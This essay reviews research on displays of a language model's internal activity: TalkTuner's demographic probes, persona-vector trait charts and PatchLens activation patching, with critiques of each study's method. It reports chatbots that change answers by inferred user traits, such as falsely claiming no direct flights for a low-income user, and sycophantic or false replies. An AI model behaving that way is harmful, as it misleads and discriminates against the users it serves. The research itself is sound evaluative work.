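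probability = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The x values are the 5,120 numbers that make up the model's activity at one layer and one word, and the w values are the weights. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%.

To train the probes, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, for example an adolescent or a man. After the user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activity at its last word. They then fitted one probe for each possible answer.

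A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore pushed the chatbot's internal activity toward one of the probe's answers or its opposite, and had GPT-4 judge which reply suited which kind of user. They asked the chatbot 30 questions for each user attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 would be right half the time by guessing.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
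|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe correct on invented conversations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Replies changed as expected | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Some of the chatbot's answers changed in worrying ways. It at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The display and the controls use different probes, though. The researchers trained the probes for the controls without the unfinished sentence, because probes trained this way changed the replies more reliably. The unfinished sentence prompts the model to guess, so the dashboard may show a guess that did not influence the reply.

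In the user study, 19 people asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, a window that also showed the chatbot's guesses about them for another, and a window that let them see and change the guesses for the third. On average, they rated their desire to see the guesses at 6.11 on a seven-point scale and their desire for the controls at 6.00, although five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was making guesses about them.

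After six exchanges, the dashboard's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, which surprised some participants. But all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and probably nobody was over 64. A dashboard that showed "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right about 86% of the time without reading anything from the chatbot. Participants' surprise is therefore not evidence that the display was accurate, though the probes may do far better on a more varied group.

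The dashboard can accurately show how the chatbot has classified a user even when the classification is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. With an ordinary chat window, he would have had to work that out himself. Nearly half of the participants also found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status lower. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

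These discoveries are the best argument for TalkTuner. But each came from comparing a few replies, and people could run a similar test by typing "I'm a man" into an ordinary chatbot. Five participants said they preferred the controls to writing longer prompts, so the dashboard may make people more likely to run such tests. A comparison group told only to try describing themselves in different ways would show how much the dashboard adds.

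Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had guessed correctly about them. Correct guesses are some reason to trust its clothing advice, but a chatbot can know a person's age and still give them a dangerous exercise plan. Chen and colleagues did not test whether participants predicted the chatbot's answers better or accepted fewer bad ones.

### A forecast of a chatbot's personality

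Many companies let people create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) introduces a display that predicts the resulting personality before anyone talks to the chatbot. It covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic (too eager to please) and honest.

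To find the direction for empathy inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they had another language model write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair called for empathy and the other for detachment. The small model then responded under each prompt to 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. The researchers removed responses that did not express the intended trait, averaged the internal activity over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, b, called a persona vector. If a is the activity at the end of a new system prompt, then:

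score = (a · b) ÷ ‖b‖

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if a is (2, 1) and b is (3, 4), then a · b is 10 and the length of b is 5, so the score is 10 / 5 = 2. A circular chart shows the scores, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

The researchers checked the scores on system prompts that a language model wrote to express each trait at a level from 1 to 5. The intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, but only 56% for sycophancy or encouragement and 34% for hallucination. The display is therefore weak on two of the three traits that the researchers included for safety. The check compared the scores with the instructions, not with what people later experienced in conversation.

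In the experiment, 80 people wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support and predicted its traits. Then 42 of them saw the chart, while the other 38 saw definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and revise the prompt.

People's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. For example, people expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that people need help anticipating how their chatbots will behave. But the predictions came from a rating scale, while the scores were relative to the most extreme system prompts the researchers generated, so the two can disagree even if a person understands the chatbot well. The predictions did correlate with the scores for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so people had a reasonable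 idea of which system prompts would produce more of a trait.

The experiment can't show whether the chart improved people's predictions, because they made none after seeing it. They only rated how well they could predict unintended behaviour, and those ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The chart also made no significant difference to how often people revised their prompts or to the personalities they ended up with.

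People with the chart reported more trust at the end, 5.60 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.13 (p = .042). The researchers conclude that the chart raised trust, which would be a concern if people had become no better at predicting the chatbot. But this group was already slightly more trusting before seeing the chart, though not significantly (p = .193), and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The result was also one of ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, so it could easily be due to chance.

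People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. One participant reported that they had asked for honesty in the system prompt, but the chart indicated that honesty was not a priority, and the chatbot then gave them false information. Nobody counted how often the chart gave correct warnings like this one, or false ones.

### Updating the display during a conversation

A chatbot's personality can also drift during a conversation, so in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) updated the display after each message, just before the chatbot replied. They used a larger model and six traits, including toxicity, romanticness and sycophancy. They also divided a · b by the square of b's length, which makes the traits easier to compare. In the example with two numbers, the score would be 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4, meaning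 that the activity extends 0.4 of the persona vector's length in that vector's direction.

The new scores were more accurate. The intended level, which now ranged from 1 to 10, accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores for every trait. Three people also read 60 of the system prompts, and their estimates of the intended level were off by one point on average.

The researchers then compared no display, a static display and the updating display in an experiment with 246 people. Participants read a chatbot's system prompt and predicted its behaviour, then talked to the chatbot and judged how it had behaved. Some of the chatbots were helpful assistants and others played a character. People with either display did better than people without one (d = 0.36), which would put about 64% of them above the average person without a display. The updating display had a similar advantage over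 the static one (d = 0.32). The displays also reduced people's overconfidence in their ability to predict the chatbot.

The 2025 experiment is the strongest evidence so far that showing people a network's internal activity can help them, since it tested their judgement and had a control group. But the gain is not convincing, because the experiment judged people's predictions against the same scores the chart showed them. A person could do well by copying the chart even if it was wrong about the chatbot. In a stricter test, independent raters would judge the chatbot's replies without seeing the scores, and their ratings would be used as the right answers.

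It is also unclear whether the display needs to be based on the network's internal activity. Karny and colleagues argue that a model may favour pleasing the user over accuracy without showing it in its reply, so a program that only reads the text could miss it. But their check of the scores doesn't test this, because the system prompts asked for each trait. Three people could estimate the level closely by reading those prompts, and a language model could probably do the same. An experiment could give one group a display made from internal activity and another an identical-looking display made by a language model that reads the conversation. The internal measurements would be useful in conversations where the two displays disagree and the internal one is right.

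### Changing activity inside a model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to teach people with no background in AI research how language models produce text, instead of reporting on a chatbot they are using. It shows a grid with a row for each word or part of a word in the prompt and a column for each layer of the model. Each cell contains the word that the model's activity comes closest to at that point, as if the model had to predict the next word before it finished calculating.

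People can also move activity from one grid to another, which researchers call activation patching. An example has three steps:

1. The learner runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model predicts "Paris".
2. The learner runs "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome".
3. The learner drags a cell from the first grid to the same layer of the second. The model runs the second prompt again with the copied activity in place.

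If the model now predicts "Paris", the copied activity was enough to change the predicted city. This does not show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same cell would matter for two other landmarks.

In the experiment, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of a language model's parts. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether a model's confidence means it is correct.

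| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Rating of own understanding, of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The difference in correct answers is inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so PatchLens may teach people considerably less than the diagram, and at best very slightly more. One question favoured the diagram because it used the word "weights", which the PatchLens lesson did not teach. Without that question, the difference falls from 1.22 questions to 0.91. As in other experiments, it was not possible to tell from people's ratings of their own understanding which group had scored higher.

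People who used PatchLens wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while the other group wrote one, a difference too large to be due to chance. PatchLens users often kept the form of an example and changed its content. For instance, one person replaced the colour with a kind of pet in "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", an example that shows the model knows only what is in the prompt.

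But access to the model's internals may not be the reason. The PatchLens lesson supplied 18 example prompts and suggested that people try one of their own. PatchLens also displays nothing until somebody runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example on the screen. A fairer comparison would add the same suggestions to the diagram. Writing prompts is a good sign of curiosity, but it did not lead to higher scores here.

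Letting people change a model's internal activity could still give them better reasons for their trust. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first saw attributions that explained a model's predictions, then steered the model by strengthening or weakening its internal activity and watched the prediction change. Once they could steer the model, six of the eight based their trust on how it responded. One participant had trusted the explanations before steering because they seemed consistent with the prediction, but afterwards valued steering as "a kind of verification of my hypothesis". However, everyone did the steps in the same order, so growing familiarity with the model could also explain the change.

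None of these results shows that people who have seen inside a model use it better. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether teaching people how language models work helps them use the models better. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not reduce how often people accepted wrong recommendations, and made them ignore right ones more often. Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses. A tool such as PatchLens could have either effect.

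### Does expertise protect people from misreading the tools?

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy students who had no background in AI research. One student wanted to know whether a model had gender stereotypes. The prompt listed pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". In the middle layers, "steward" ranked highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The high ranking of "steward" looks like a stereotype, but it came from a single prompt, and the student wasn't sure how to draw conclusions about the model in general.

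Professionals make similar mistakes with other interpretability tools, though expertise should help here because a trained researcher would try many prompts before drawing a conclusion. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists trusted the output of such tools too much and used it to support conclusions that the methods could not justify. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten people who worked with machine learning tried a tool that explains a model's predictions. Most of them could answer questions with it, but they struggled with background ideas such as how common each class is before considering a particular case. The researchers recommend good tutorials even for experienced users.

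Those two studies did not use displays of internal activity, and working with models is not the same as studying their internals. But the studies suggest that designers can't rely on professional users to know a tool's limits. A warning beside each result might help more than one in an introduction, because people see it when they are about to draw a conclusion. In PatchLens, for instance, the message next to a successful patch could state that the result applies only to one cell and one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues say their current version does this only partly.

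### What a false display would reveal

High user ratings are common in this research, but they are weak evidence that an interface helps people. In *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), 31 graduate students spent five to seven minutes with each of seven tools that visualise neural networks. They gave NeuroViz, the researchers' own tool, the highest average ratings for usability and trust, but the researchers did not test whether the students had learned more from it. TalkTuner, Neural Transparency and PatchLens were also evaluated by their own developers, with only one session per participant. People may like a display at first because it is new, then lose interest after a month of use.

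An experiment with false scores could help separate a display's appeal from its usefulness. One group would see the real trait scores for their chatbot, another would see scores from a different chatbot, and a third would see none. All three would then predict how their chatbot will reply to new messages. If people rate the false scores as helpful as the real ones, the ratings mainly measure how convincing the display looks. If only the real scores improve predictions, the improvement must come from the information in them. The experimenters would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

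There is good reason to expect a false display to convince people. Even random highlights on hotel reviews seem to have made people follow a model more. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research in which heat maps often looked similar whether or not the network had learned anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

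The helpfulness ratings for Neural Transparency would probably not pass this test. Participants had little chance to find out whether a score was wrong, and many would expect a chatbot for emotional support to score highly on empathy anyway. The study's finding of higher trust is doubtful even without the test. The finding that people predicted better with the updating display could pass, but only if independent ratings of the chatbot's behaviour confirm the improvement.

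The surest finding about TalkTuner, tested on 120 questions, is that changing its internal settings changes the chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether this helps people discover real bias, because the controls may push the model's activity further than a real user's messages would and so exaggerate its stereotypes. Researchers could check this by having men and women send the same requests and seeing whether the chatbot's answers differ in the way the controls suggest.

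People using PatchLens might write just as many prompts if the grid showed false words, because the lesson and the empty screen would still encourage them to. An experimenter could test whether the real words teach people anything by giving one group the correct grid and another a grid with the words shuffled between layers. Both groups would then predict which patches will change "Rome" to "Paris" for new pairs of landmarks. If the display helps people understand what happens inside the model, only the first group should improve with practice.
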